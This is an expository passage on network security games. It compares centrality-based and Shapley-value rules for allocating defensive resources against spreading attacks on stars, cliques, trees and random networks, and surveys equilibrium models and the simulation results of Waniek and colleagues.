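In practice that is often true, but it doesn't follow from their theorem. Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020), in *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem*, warn against this inference in a related game where a defender vaccinates some nodes, an attacker infects others, and the infection spreads to every node it can reach. If the defender has enough budget to vaccinate every node, the best defence is obvious however hard the attacker's problem is. The same holds in the security diffusion game when the budget is large enough to keep every node safe until time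 T.

Nabli and colleagues also show that the defender's problem can be harder than the attacker's. They classified the game with and without a final stage in which the defender responds to the infection. Without that stage, if all nodes have the same cost and value, the attacker's problem is easy because the best attack infects one node in each of the largest connected pieces left after vaccination. Choosing which nodes to vaccinate is still NP-complete. If costs and values differ between nodes, the attacker's problem becomes NP-complete and the defender's moves up to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. The defender must then determine whether some defence works against every attack, and even checking a proposed defence can be as hard as an NP-complete problem.

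With the final stage included, the game with arbitrary costs and values is among the hardest problems in the next class up, Σ₃ᵖ. In *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) proved that this remains true when every cost and value is 1. They also cite a proof that the version with arbitrary costs and values is just as hard on trees.

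These games differ from the security diffusion game, in which the defender can divide resources in any amounts and protection only slows the attacker. Waniek and colleagues did not determine the computational complexity of the defender's problem in their game. The comparison makes it likely that the problem is hard in general, and is a reason not to assume that the defender's problem is easy whenever the attacker's is.

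### Cliques, stars and trees

In a clique, every node is linked to every other. The best attack takes the nodes in order of their resource, starting with the least protected. The best defence is the Uniform rule, whatever the budget and the time limit.

The proof compares two nodes that fall one after the other, where the later one has more resource. A unit of resource delays the attack more on the earlier node, because the attacker holds fewer of that node's neighbours when it falls. Giving both nodes the average of the two amounts therefore slows the attack, except for the first two captures, where the delay per unit is the same. Repeating this step leads to equal amounts on all nodes.

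Under the best possible defence of a ten-node clique with a budget of 100, the first two captures take 19 units of time each, the third takes 9.5 and the tenth about 2. Even this defence loses two nodes by time 40 and all ten by time 73.

This theorem can't distinguish between the allocation rules, because all nodes in a clique have the same score, so every rule that gives a defined answer becomes the Uniform rule.

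In a star network, the attacker must take the centre first or second, because each outer node (a leaf) is connected only to the centre. The best defence takes one of three forms.

| Situation | Centre gets | Each leaf gets |
|---|---|---|
| Φ ≥ (n − 1)(n − 2) and T ≤ (Φ + 2(n − 1))/n | (Φ − (n − 1)(n − 2))/n | (Φ + n − 2)/n |
| Φ < (n − 1)(n − 2) and T ≤ (Φ + n − 1)/(n − 1) | 0 | Φ/(n − 1) |
| All other cases | Φ | 0 |

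In the first two situations the attacker captures nothing in time, and the allocation is the one given by the Equality rule. Under the theorem, a capture that would finish exactly at T is too late. So on a star the defender should use the Equality rule if it can stop the first capture, and otherwise put the whole budget on the centre.

The published theorem divides the cases by time limit alone and gives the condition on the budget only in the proof. The condition is necessary because, with ten nodes, a budget of 100 and a time limit of 12, the published version would put the whole budget on the leaves, and the attacker would take the undefended centre at time 9.

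The switch to the centre makes sense because a unit of resource there delays every attack on two or more nodes. A unit on a leaf delays only attacks that include that leaf, and the attacker can leave the best-protected leaves until last. The path a–b–c is a three-node star, so the theorem covers it. With a budget of 18, the Equality rule keeps all three nodes safe up to time 7.33. After that, the best defence puts all 18 units on b. The attacker then needs 21 units of time to take two nodes, compared with 16 under the High Shapley degree rule and 15 under the Uniform rule.

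One part of this result carries over to every network. To stop all captures, the defender must raise each node's degree plus resource to at least T, which is possible whenever

$$\sum_{v}\max\bigl(0,\;T-d(v)\bigr)\le\Phi$$

If the budget passes this test, the Equality rule is optimal because it loses no nodes. The test takes one pass through the nodes, so a defender who knows T should run it before computing any centrality score.

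A tree is a connected network without loops. When the attacker captures a new node v, it already holds exactly one of v's neighbours, because holding two would mean the network had a loop. Capturing v therefore takes time d(v) + φ(v) regardless of the order of captures, and the best attack is the largest connected set of nodes that contains the seed node and has a total capture time of less than T.

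The algorithm of Waniek and colleagues builds this set from the ends of the branches inwards. For each node v and each number k, it stores the quickest set of k nodes made up of v and nodes further out, combining these results branch by branch. The number of steps grows as n³ for one seed node, so trying every seed takes about n⁴ steps.

It also follows that no allocation can change the time needed to capture an entire tree, because the nodes' capture times always add up to Φ + 2(n − 1). The defender can only influence how many nodes fall before then, by making the attacker spend more of that time early.

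The paper's abstract mentions best strategies for both players on cliques, stars and trees, but the theorem for trees covers only the attack. A defender can use it to evaluate any given allocation on a tree exactly, but it does not give the best allocation.

### Small networks and listed attacks

For small networks of any shape, Waniek and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the attack. It relies on the fact that the time to capture the next node depends on which nodes the attacker already holds and not on the order in which they fell. The shortest time needed to hold a set C is therefore

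$$\tau^{*}(C)=\min_{v\in C}\left[\tau^{*}(C\setminus\{v\})+\frac{d(v)+\phi(v)}{|N(v)\cap C|}\right]$$

The minimum runs over the nodes that could have fallen last, leaving out the seed. The algorithm starts from the seed node, extends every set it can reach by one neighbour at a time, and drops any set that takes too long. (Like the proof, it starts the clock after the seed has fallen, so the user must first deduct the seed's own time from T.)

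The number of operations grows as 2ⁿn². A network of 20 nodes has about a million sets but more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the method is far faster than trying every order. But a network of 100 nodes has more than 10³⁰ sets, and the method only works if the time limit rules out nearly all of them.

Waniek, Elbassioni and colleagues have a faster method for tree-like networks without large hubs, again for the version without a defender. Treewidth is the usual measure of how closely a network resembles a tree. It is 1 for a tree and rises as loops overlap. For a fixed treewidth θ and highest degree δ, the running time grows only in proportion to n. But it also includes the square of (θδ)!, which is already about 2 × 10¹⁷ when θ = 3 and δ = 4, so the method is not practical. The result does show that overlapping loops and hubs cause the difficulty.

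All of these algorithms solve the attacker's side. For the defender, Waniek and colleagues offer a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The user first lists the attack sequences to guard against. Once a sequence γ is fixed, so is the number of neighbours the attacker holds at each step, written q(γ,j) for step j. Capture times are then simple sums in the unknown amounts of resource, and the program is

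$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise } & k\\ \text{subject to } & \phi(v)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{v}\phi(v)\le\Phi\\ & \sum_{j\le i}\frac{d(\gamma_j)+\phi(\gamma_j)}{q(\gamma,j)}\;\ge\; a(\gamma,i)\,T \quad\text{for every listed } \gamma \text{ and every step } i\\ & \sum_{i}a(\gamma,i)\ge k \quad\text{for every listed } \gamma\end{aligned}$$

Each a(γ,i) is either 0 or 1. It can be 1 only if the ith capture in sequence γ would come at T or later, in which case that node is safe. The program finds the allocation that maximises k, the number of nodes saved under the worst listed attack.

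The answer is the best defence against the listed attacks, but there is no guarantee of how well it works against any other. Listing every attack quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. A star of ten nodes has 725,760 full attack sequences and a clique of ten has 3,628,800, each with ten time constraints. Waniek and colleagues tried the complete list only on networks of six nodes. The method suits a defender who has good reason to rule out most attacks, for instance because the attacker can enter only at a few known points.

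### A star of ten nodes

The theorem for stars lets us compare the allocation rules with the best defence. The figures below are for a star with a centre and nine leaves, and a budget of 100. They are new calculations from the game's formulas and do not come from Waniek and colleagues.

Under Michalak and colleagues' formula, the centre has a Shapley degree of 1/10 + 9 × 1/2 = 4.6 and each leaf has 1/2 + 1/10 = 0.6. The scores add up to 10, so the High Shapley degree rule gives the centre 46 units and each leaf 6. Capturing the centre then takes 9 + 46 = 55 units of time, and capturing a leaf takes 1 + 6 = 7. An attacker who starts with a leaf captures it at time 7, the centre at time 62, and another leaf every 7 units after that.

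| Rule | Centre gets | Each leaf gets | First capture at | Lost by T = 10 | Lost by T = 40 | Lost by T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 2.8 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Low Shapley degree | 1.4 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Low degree | 1.2 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Uniform | 10 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| High closeness | 17.3 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| High Shapley degree | 46 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
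| High degree | 50 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| High betweenness | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both Shapley closeness rules give the same allocation as the Uniform rule because all ten nodes are within two links of one another. The High Shapley betweenness rule, with Szczepański's rescaling, gives the centre 13.3 units and each leaf 9.6, and the network loses as many nodes as under the Uniform rule at all three times.

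At T = 10 the budget is large enough to stop the first capture. The flatter allocations do this, but the three rules that favour the centre most strongly each lose a leaf. At T = 40 no allocation can save every node, and those three rules do best. The Equality rule, which was ideal at T = 10, loses three nodes because the centre falls as easily as a leaf and gives the attacker access to all the others. At T = 100 only the High betweenness rule still loses just one node. No leaf lies between any two other nodes, so this rule puts the whole budget on the centre, which is exactly the best defence.

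On a star, the best kind of rule therefore depends on whether the budget can stop the first capture. Here the threshold is T = 11.8. Keeping every node safe until time 40 would take a budget of 382, and keeping them safe until time 100 would take 982.

A defender who doesn't know the time limit, T, should still put all the defence on the centre of a star. At worst, this loses one more node than the best allocation for that time limit, and only when T is 11.8 or less. The Equality rule can lose eight more nodes than the best allocation.

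The High Shapley degree rule is a compromise on this star, but not an especially good one. At every time limit, either the Equality rule or the High betweenness rule does at least as well. The High Shapley degree rule also performs almost exactly like the simpler High degree rule. The exact results give no particular reason to base defence on the Shapley value.

### Adding a ring around the star

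The advice to protect the centre depends on the leaves being connected only through it. Joining the nine leaves in a ring turns the star into a wheel of ten nodes, and the same formulas give very different losses by T = 40, again with a budget of 100.

| Rule | Nodes lost on the star | Nodes lost on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the centre | 1 | 10 |
| High betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| High degree | 1 | 3 |
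| High Shapley degree | 1 | 3 |
| Uniform | 2 | 3 |
| Equality | 3 | 3 |

Putting all 100 units of resource on the centre is the best defence on the star, but it is the worst in the table once nine extra links join the rim nodes in a ring. The rim nodes have no protection, so the attacker takes at most 3 units of time to capture each one and holds all nine by time 25.5. The centre, with all its neighbours captured, falls about 12 units later.

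Most real networks have many loops, so this seriously limits what stars can show. Cliques have the opposite problem, with so many loops that no node stands out and the rules all agree. Between these extremes, the exact results give a test for stopping the first capture and ways to compute the attack on trees and small networks, but no formula for the best defence.

The High degree and High Shapley degree rules adapt to the ring better than the High betweenness rule. The centre's share of the budget falls from 50 to 25 per cent under High degree and from 46 to 23.5 per cent under High Shapley degree, but only from 100 to 83 per cent under High betweenness.

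The centre's Shapley degree drops from 4.6 to 2.35 because each of its neighbours now has three links instead of one, not because the attacker can now go round it. The score would also be 2.35 if each leaf of the original star had instead gained two dead-end neighbours, even though the attacker would still have no way round the centre.

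## Equilibrium analysis: the best defence when an attack spreads at random

A defender who uses a centrality rule ranks the nodes first, with no guarantee that the ranking suits the attack. The defender could instead write down the expected loss under each division of the budget and choose the division with the smallest loss. This is usually infeasible when the attacker steers the spread, but it is easier when the spread is random, because the attacker then chooses only which node to hit first.

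### Equal security for equal nodes

The simplest case has two targets. Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016), in *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, give them security levels s₁ and s₂. The attacker sees both levels and attacks one target, with a probability of success of 1/(1 + s). A successful attack reaches the other target with probability q, and there it has to succeed again. If the attacker starts with target 1, the expected number of targets lost is

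$$L_1=\frac{1}{1+s_1}+\frac{q}{(1+s_1)(1+s_2)}$$

The last fraction is the chance of losing both targets. It is the same wherever the attack starts, so the attacker picks the less secure target. If the defender has a fixed total to divide, an equal split minimises both parts of the loss, because it maximises both the lower security level and the product (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂). With two units to divide and q = 1/2, the expected loss is 0.63 targets if each target gets one unit, and 1.17 if one target gets both.

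Bachrach and his co-authors proved this for a defender who also chooses how much to spend. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, reached a similar result for any number of identical targets with no contagion between them. In their model, a target's protection is the probability that it is covered when the attack comes. With ten targets and guards for five, an attacker is sure to succeed if the guards always stand at the same five, because he can attack one of the others. If the guards rotate so that every target is covered half the time, he succeeds only half the time. Any cover above the lowest level is wasted, because the attacker chooses a target with the least cover.

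These arguments require targets that are alike in value and position, and Bachrach and colleagues left both unequal values and networks to later work. As a small network example, suppose the defender divides three units of security over the path a–b–c, with the same contest at each node, and every successful attack goes on to all neighbours (q = 1). With one unit on each node, the defender loses 1.00 nodes on average if b is attacked and 0.88 if an end is attacked, so the attacker chooses b. The two attacks do equal damage when b has about 1.3 units and each end has 0.85, which reduces the worst average loss to 0.90 nodes.

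So the defender should even out the expected damage from the possible attacks. Equal security does this only when the nodes are alike. The Equality rule makes the first capture equally hard at every node, so these proofs don't support it outside symmetrical networks, even under random spread. Waniek and colleagues report that it does not do particularly well against steered spread.

### When the payoff is a centrality score

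A High rule is most likely to do well in a game where the payoffs are the nodes' centralities. Riehl and Cao (2015) analyse such a game in *Optimal Defensive Resource Allocation for a Centrality-Based Security Game on Multi-Hop Networks*. An attacker tries to disable one node of a communication network, and the attack can't spread to other nodes. If the node is unprotected, the network loses an amount equal to the node's centrality, aᵢ. The defender can protect δ nodes at a time, and the attacker knows the network but can't see which nodes are protected at that moment.

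At equilibrium, the defender protects node i with probability

$$z_i=1-\frac{V}{a_i},\qquad V=\frac{k-\delta}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}1/a_j}$$

where the sum runs over the k most central nodes. The algorithm adds nodes in order of centrality until the next one has a score below V, and the remaining nodes get no protection. The formula makes (1 − zᵢ)aᵢ equal to V for every node with protection, so the expected damage is again the same at each.

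Riehl and Cao use a five-node network to explain betweenness, which they measure with the ends of each path included, but they don't solve the game on that network. Their algorithm gives the following answer for a defender who can protect one node at a time.

| Betweenness of the node | Chance of protection under a High rule | Best chance of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29% | 47% |
| 0.50 (two nodes) | 19% each | 20% each |
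| 0.45 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 1% |

Under the High rule, an attack on the most central node causes an expected loss of 0.53. The expected loss is 0.40 under the best defence, 0.50 if the most central node is always protected, and 0.60 under equal division. The High rule is therefore better than equal division but worse than the other two. Proportional shares spread protection too evenly in this game, even though the score measures the damage perfectly.

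Predictably protecting the top nodes also leads to higher expected losses than the equilibrium defence on real data. For a wireless network in Santa Barbara, with three nodes under attack and three protected, Riehl and Cao found an expected loss of 0.539 if the defender always protects the three most central nodes, compared with 0.342 for the equilibrium defence.

The same arithmetic applies to one kind of contagion. Lou and colleagues also studied linked targets, in a model where security can stop the direct attack but has no effect on its spread. Once a node falls, the attack passes along each link with a fixed probability. The average number of nodes that fall if the attack gets in at a given node is therefore fixed, and it can replace aᵢ in Riehl and Cao's formula. This average is the single-node influence that Chen and Teng compared with their Shapley centrality. If one defender protects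 all the nodes and the nodes have equal value, the best defence in this model depends on single-node influence, not Shapley centrality.

### Protection that blocks the spread

Protecting one node can save others, just as a vaccinated person doesn't pass on the disease. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models this effect. Node i is immune with probability qᵢ, its level of protection. The infection starts at one node and reaches every node connected to it by a path of susceptible nodes. An immune node blocks every path through it.

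The important nodes in this model are gatekeepers. Node j is a gatekeeper between i and k if every path between them passes through j. When protection levels are small, the best level for a node depends mainly on its gatekeeping centrality, which is the number of pairs for which it is a gatekeeper. This gives the same ranking as betweenness in a tree, but the rankings can differ in other networks because a node can lie on many shortest paths even when longer paths avoid it.

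Acemoglu and his co-authors found that when owners each choose how much to protect their own node, their choices follow a different measure. Owners care how well others shield their own node, and they buy less protection when good gatekeepers are nearby. Under a random attack, all owners buy less than would be best for the network, and the shortfall is largest at the node with the highest gatekeeping centrality.

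If the attacker picks the target, owners may instead buy too much security, because each wants to be slightly safer than the others so that the attack goes elsewhere. *Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) found both outcomes in a related model of stolen documents, with too much security when agents share little information and too little when they share a lot. A single defender with one budget, as in the security diffusion game, avoids both problems.

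### When to put everything on a hub

The only gatekeeper in a star network is its centre, which suggests concentrating the defence there. In *Robust Networks*, Sanjeev Goyal and Adrien Vigier let the defender design the network as well as protect it. If the defender puts d units on a node and the attacker puts in a units, the attack normally succeeds with probability a/(a + d). A successful attack then spreads to every node it can reach through nodes with less than one unit of defence. The value of each surviving connected piece rises more than proportionally with its size, as it would if every member could exchange information with every other.

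Goyal and Vigier proved that if both budgets are small compared with the number of nodes, the best design is a star with all the defence on the hub, and the attacker also puts everything into the hub. Suppose there are 100 nodes, both sides have four units, and a connected piece is worth the square of its share of the nodes. Attacking the hub destroys the whole network with probability 1/2, so the expected remaining value is 0.5. Attacking four leaves would remove only those nodes, and the remaining value would be 0.96² = 0.92. With 12 nodes, the attacker would do better to attack four leaves, because the remaining value would be only 0.44. When both budgets are large, dense networks with dispersed defence do better than the star.

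A defender could instead build several hubs and divide the defence among them. The attacker can then divide the attack in the same proportions, and the average number of survivors is the same as on the star. The star is still better, because either the whole network survives or none of it does, and one large connected piece is worth more than two halves. This argument doesn't apply if the defender only counts surviving nodes, as in the security diffusion game. The theorem also assumes that the defender can choose the links, so it doesn't imply that the defender of an existing network should protect its largest hub.

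### A formula for small budgets

The most detailed formula for an existing network is in Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues (2026), *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion*. They use the infection model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, but let each node i have its own value, zᵢ to the defender and ηᵢ to the attacker. The defender first sets the protection levels q. The attacker sees these levels and then chooses the probability of starting the attack at each node.

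Both sides have quadratic costs. The defender's cost is (α/2)Σqᵢ², so the marginal cost of protecting a node rises with the protection it already has. The attacker's cost is (θ/2)Σφᵢ², where φᵢ is the probability that the attack starts at node i (in this model φ is the attacker's choice, not the defender's resource). Concentrating the attack on a few nodes therefore costs more than spreading it out.

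The solution rests on two measures of what protection can block:

- One-node protection, written $a^{i}_{jk}$, is 1 if removing node i alone stops the infection from travelling between j and k, and 0 otherwise. It is also 1 if i is itself j or k.
- Two-node protection, written $b^{(i,h)}_{jk}$, is 1 if removing i and h together separates j from k but removing either alone does not.

In a ring, for example, no single node separates the others, because the infection can go round the other way, but two nodes that aren't neighbours together split the rest into two parts.

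Botteghi and colleagues proved that when protection is expensive (α is large) and θ is large enough, the best protection levels are approximately

$$q^{*}\approx\frac{1}{\alpha}\,s+\frac{1}{\alpha^{2}}\,Ms,\qquad s_i=\frac1n\sum_{j,k}a^{i}_{jk}\,z_k$$

If every node is worth 1, the network is connected, and the attack is equally likely to start at any node, then the leading term, sᵢ, is the expected number of nodes saved by making node i immune and leaving the others unprotected. Unlike the Shapley scores, this weight is defined as a loss averted.

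The matrix M corrects for pairs. If the attack is exactly uniform, its entry for two different nodes i and h is

$$M_{ih}=\frac1n\sum_{j,k}\left(b^{(i,h)}_{jk}-a^{i}_{jk}a^{h}_{jk}\right)z_k$$

Two nodes raise each other's protection if together they block what neither blocks alone, and lower it if they block the same routes. The three Shapley measures give no such bonus, so this is an advantage, but only for pairs. The trio in the vaccination example would need a three-node measure, which Botteghi and colleagues mention but don't develop.

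The attacker's values and the cost θ appear only in M. The leading term is therefore the best defence against a random attack, even though the game's attacker is strategic. A large θ keeps the attack close to uniform, and the best defence might be different if the attacker could freely put all their effort into the best starting point.

### The star, the wheel and the bridges

The leading term is easy to calculate for the ten-node star with equal node values and a uniform attack. The calculations in this section are new and do not come from Botteghi and colleagues.

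Suppose only the centre is immune. If the attack starts there, all ten nodes survive. If it starts at one of the nine leaves, the other nine nodes survive. The total over the ten possible starting points is 10 + 9 × 9 = 91, an average of 9.1 surviving nodes. If only one leaf is immune, all ten nodes survive when the attack starts at that leaf, and only that leaf survives otherwise. The total is then 10 + 9 = 19, an average of 1.9. The weights are therefore 91 for the centre and 19 for each leaf, so the centre gets 91/262, or about 35 per cent of the total. It gets 46 per cent under the High Shapley degree rule and 50 per cent under High degree.

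The 35 per cent depends on the quadratic cost, so it does not by itself show that the Shapley rule overprotects the centre. The table compares the allocations in two ways. In the middle column, the protection levels of all ten nodes add up to 1, enough to guarantee one node's immunity. The last column uses the quadratic cost with a small budget and gives each allocation's saving as a percentage of the best possible.

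| Allocation | Centre's share | Nodes saved, fixed total | Saving compared with the best, quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High betweenness | 100% | 9.1 | 85% |
| High degree | 50% | 5.0 | 97% |
| High Shapley degree | 46% | 4.8 | 98% |
| Leading term | 35% | 4.0 | 100% |
| Uniform | 10% | 2.4 | 77% |

When the total budget is fixed, as in the security diffusion game, all of it should go to the centre. This is also the exact answer on a star when a steered attack is too long to stop at the first capture. With a quadratic cost, the High Shapley degree rule gets within 2 per cent of the best saving, and High degree nearly does too. The form of the cost matters far more here than the choice between those two rules.

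On the ten-node wheel, the rim nodes stay connected when the centre is immune, so protecting the centre saves 1.9 nodes, the same as protecting a rim node. The leading term therefore gives every node a 10 per cent share. Making any two nodes immune also leaves the others connected, so the correction for pairs keeps the shares equal. The High Shapley degree rule still gives the centre 23.5 per cent, because its score doesn't account for the path around the rim.

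The difference is larger when a network has bridges. Botteghi and colleagues applied their formula to 30 nodes in three communities of ten, joined in a row by two links. The four nodes at the ends of those links received the most protection. To compare this with the centrality rules, we assume each community is a clique. Making one of those four nodes immune then saves 14 or 15 nodes on average, compared with about two for any other node.

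| Allocation | Share of the four bridge nodes together |
|---|---|
| High betweenness | 100% |
| Leading term | 53% |
| High degree | 14.6% |
| High Shapley degree | 14.4% |
| Uniform | 13.3% |

A bridge node has ten links and the others have nine, so degree and Shapley degree hardly distinguish them. The High Shapley betweenness rule with Szczepański's rescaling can't help much, since it never gives a node more than a third above its equal share. This is a serious weakness of the Shapley rules for a defender who fears random spread between tightly knit groups. Ordinary betweenness is much closer to the right measure, although it would still favour the centre of the wheel.

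Botteghi and colleagues also varied the values of the nodes. Nodes near the ones the defender valued most received more protection. Surprisingly, the nodes the attacker valued most tended to receive less. Their explanation is that the attacker avoids a direct assault and starts some distance away.

### Tests with other kinds of contagion

The formula assumes that the infection has had time to reach every node it can. Botteghi and colleagues therefore tried the resulting allocation in simulations that run step by step. At each step, a healthy node's risk depends on the share of its neighbours that are infected, and protection lowers that risk. They used three versions:

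- Infected nodes never recover.
- Infected nodes recover with probability 0.2 at each step and can catch the infection again.
- A node becomes infected once the infected share of its neighbours passes a threshold, set at 0.2, and recovers with probability 0.1.

In all three, the optimised allocation kept the infection smaller than either no protection or the same protection levels randomly reassigned among the nodes. The advantage was clearest for medium budgets, because with very little protection no allocation achieves much, and with a lot almost any allocation works.

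This is good evidence that the formula puts protection in sensible places even when its infection model is wrong, but weak evidence that the formula beats a centrality rule, because a random reshuffle ignores the network. Botteghi and colleagues did not test degree, betweenness or any Shapley measure in these simulations, and High degree or High Shapley degree might also have beaten the reshuffle.

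The approximation may fail for larger budgets, and the time needed to compute exact infection probabilities grows exponentially with the size of the network. Botteghi and colleagues suggest replacing a node's infection probability with the expected number of infection paths that reach it, up to a maximum length. Computing this number takes about as long as multiplying matrices, and the results hardly depended on the maximum length. However, a node with ten open paths counts as ten times as exposed as a node with one, even though either can be infected only once.

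### When protection saves only the node itself

Gatekeepers matter because immune nodes stop the infection. By contrast, *Stackelberg Security Games with Contagious Attacks on a Network* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks whose spread no node can block, so an attack on one node hits every node within k links of it. A node that is hit survives if it has enough resources to meet its own requirement, and the defender wants to limit the worst total loss.

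On a star with k = 1 and equal nodes, this removes the case for protecting the centre. An attack there hits every node, and each unit of resource saves one node wherever the defender puts it. A defender who can fully protect three of ten nodes loses the other seven, whichever three they choose.

Bai and his co-authors also let the defender move resources between neighbours once the attack has begun, as cities might lend each other doctors. A node that lends a resource no longer has it, so the defender needs one unit for every node in the star. If neighbours could share a resource without giving it up, one unit at the centre would protect every node.

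When nodes differ in value, the best defence depends on both their value and their position in the network. In one example, a defender has ten million masks to distribute among North American cities, and each city needs one mask per inhabitant. If a disease stays in the city where it starts, the defender should protect the largest cities first. If it spreads to neighbouring cities, the best plan covers Toronto, Chicago, Houston, San Diego and Miami and leaves New York without masks. Under this plan, the worst outbreak affects 8.4 million people.

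Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even when resources can't move. Their earlier paper, *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation* (2020), notes that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the attack doesn't spread. If it does spread, a fast algorithm can still determine whether some defence prevents all losses, much like the test for stopping the first capture in the security diffusion game.

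### What the defender has to know

Each optimum is only as good as the information behind it.

| Best defence | What the defender must know |
|---|---|
| Equal security (Bachrach and colleagues, Lou and colleagues) | That the nodes are alike and the attacker will choose the weakest |
| Equal expected damage (Riehl and Cao) | The damage from losing each node, and that the attacker can't see which nodes have protection at that moment |
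| All on the hub (*Robust Networks*) | The size of both budgets; the defender must also control the links |
| Gatekeeping (Acemoglu and colleagues) | The complete network, where attacks are likely to start, and that only immune nodes stop the spread |
| Low-budget formula (Botteghi and colleagues) | The same, plus the value of each node, the cost of protection and, for the correction, the attacker's values and costs |
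| Protection of single nodes (Bai and colleagues) | How far an attack reaches, what each node needs and is worth, and how much neighbours can lend |

The Shapley degree needs much less information, only the number of links at a node and at each of its neighbours. It is also less sensitive to errors in the map. Suppose the three communities above have an unrecorded link between an ordinary member of the first and an ordinary member of the second. The two bridge nodes between those communities are then no longer gatekeepers, so protecting either of them saves about two nodes instead of 14 or 15. A defender using the low-budget formula would still give each of them more than seven times as much as an ordinary node.

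## Simulations: fifteen defence rules against an attacker who steers the spread

When the attacker steers the spread, there is no known formula for the best defence of an irregular network, so Waniek and colleagues tested fifteen allocation rules in simulated security diffusion games. In the abstract, they report that defence based on centrality is often effective, "particularly for centrality measures based on the Shapley value". In the conclusion, they go further and state that the defender does best with one of the Shapley-based measures, but their results are more mixed than that.

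### The networks, the budget and the rules

The simulations use five methods of generating a network at random, each with 80 or 1,000 nodes.

| Network | How the program builds it | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | Nodes join one at a time with three links each, mostly to nodes that already have many | about 6 |
| Scale-free | Each node has 2 to 10 links, small numbers being far more common, and chance decides who links to whom | about 2.8 |
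| Random graph | Every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link | 10 |
| Small world | Each node in a ring links to its ten nearest, then a quarter of the links move to random places | 10 |
| Random tree | Every possible tree is equally likely | about 2 |

The scale-free networks here lack the enormous hubs that the term usually suggests, because no node can have more than ten links. Their best-connected node has no more links than an average node in the random graphs. Large hubs appear only under preferential attachment, where the oldest nodes end up with roughly 3√n links, or about 27 in a network of 80 nodes and 95 in a network of 1,000.

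The budget is always 10n, an average of ten units of resource per node, and the time limit is n. For each combination of network type, defence and attack, Waniek and colleagues averaged the losses over 100 games, each on a new network.

With these numbers the defender can't prevent the first capture. Doing so would take 5,600 units on a random graph of 80 nodes, where the budget is 800, and 990,000 units on one of 1,000 nodes, where the budget is 10,000. This puts the Equality rule at a disadvantage, because it is designed only to delay the first capture.

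Three of the fifteen rules, Uniform, Equality and Random, ignore centrality. Random draws a number between 0 and 1 for each node and divides the budget in proportion to these numbers. The other twelve rules are the High and Low versions of degree, closeness, betweenness and their three Shapley counterparts. The motive for High betweenness comes from finance, where the failure of a bank that lies between many others can bring down the system. Low betweenness and High closeness both protect "pulse-takers", people in an organisation whom everyone can reach easily although little passes through them.

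### How the attacker chooses the next node

The attacker knows the allocation and which nodes have already been captured. A Greedy attacker always takes the node that can be captured most quickly. A Majority attacker takes the node with the most captured neighbours, no matter how much resource that node has.

Suppose two candidate nodes each have 10 units of resource. One has 2 links and one captured neighbour, and the other has 20 links and two captured neighbours. An attacker using Greedy captures the node with 2 links, which takes 12 units of time. An attacker using Majority captures the node with 20 links, which takes 15 units of time but gives access to up to 18 new neighbours.

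Waniek and colleagues also combine the two in three ways:

- Mixed uses Greedy with a fixed probability at each step, and Majority otherwise.
- Epsilon-Decreasing starts with Majority and shifts gradually to Greedy. At time t it uses Greedy with probability t/T.
- Epsilon-First uses Majority until a set share of the time has gone, and only Greedy after that.

Under the last two heuristics, the attacker tries to open up the network early and collect the easy captures later. Under every heuristic, the attacker starts from the seed node that leads to the most captures.

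On the smaller networks, the simulations also include an optimal attack, computed with the exact algorithm. This is practical with 80 nodes only because the attacker runs out of time after a modest number of captures. With 1,000 nodes it is impractical, so the strongest attack used is the best of the heuristics.

At 80 nodes, attacks that were mostly Greedy usually came close to the optimum, and replacing the optimal attack with the best heuristic barely changed the overall ranking of the defences. At 1,000 nodes, the strongest heuristic was usually some version of Epsilon-First, but nobody knows how far it fell short of the best attack. Waniek, Elbassioni and colleagues proved that, in the game without a defender, Greedy and Majority each fall behind the best attack on the worst networks by a factor that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

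The attacker sees the allocation before choosing an attack, so a defence is only as good as its result against the most damaging one, and an average over many attacks can mislead. On random graphs of 80 nodes, High closeness did better than Low closeness on average over all the attacks, but Low closeness was one of the two best rules against the optimal attack. At 1,000 nodes, High betweenness produced both the best and the worst results of any rule. It did very well against Majority, which goes straight into heavily protected nodes, and badly against Greedy, which avoids them, as an attacker who can choose will.

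### The best defence on each network

The table lists the rules that lost the fewest nodes to the strongest available attack.

| Network | 80 nodes, optimal attack | 1,000 nodes, best heuristic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential attachment | High Shapley degree, Low Shapley closeness | High degree |
| Scale-free | High Shapley degree, High Shapley closeness | Low Shapley degree |
| Random graph | Low closeness, Low betweenness | Near tie: High degree, High closeness, High Shapley degree, High Shapley closeness |
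| Small world | Low closeness, Low degree | Low Shapley closeness |
| Random tree | High Shapley degree | High degree |

Shapley-based rules lead in five of the ten cases, ordinary centrality rules lead in four, and the two tie in the other. Half of the twelve centrality rules are Shapley-based, so choosing winners at random would give a similar split. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the defender does best with a Shapley-based measure.

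Elsewhere in the paper, Waniek and colleagues call the rules based on Shapley degree and Shapley closeness "valid choices, albeit not always the best ones", a more modest claim that fits the results better. At 80 nodes these rules were usually near the top even when they weren't the best, which might reasonably matter to a defender who doesn't know what kind of network they have. Waniek and colleagues also describe them as "consistently more efficient" than the ordinary measures, but that is too strong for the optimal attack, where ordinary measures do best on random graphs and small worlds.

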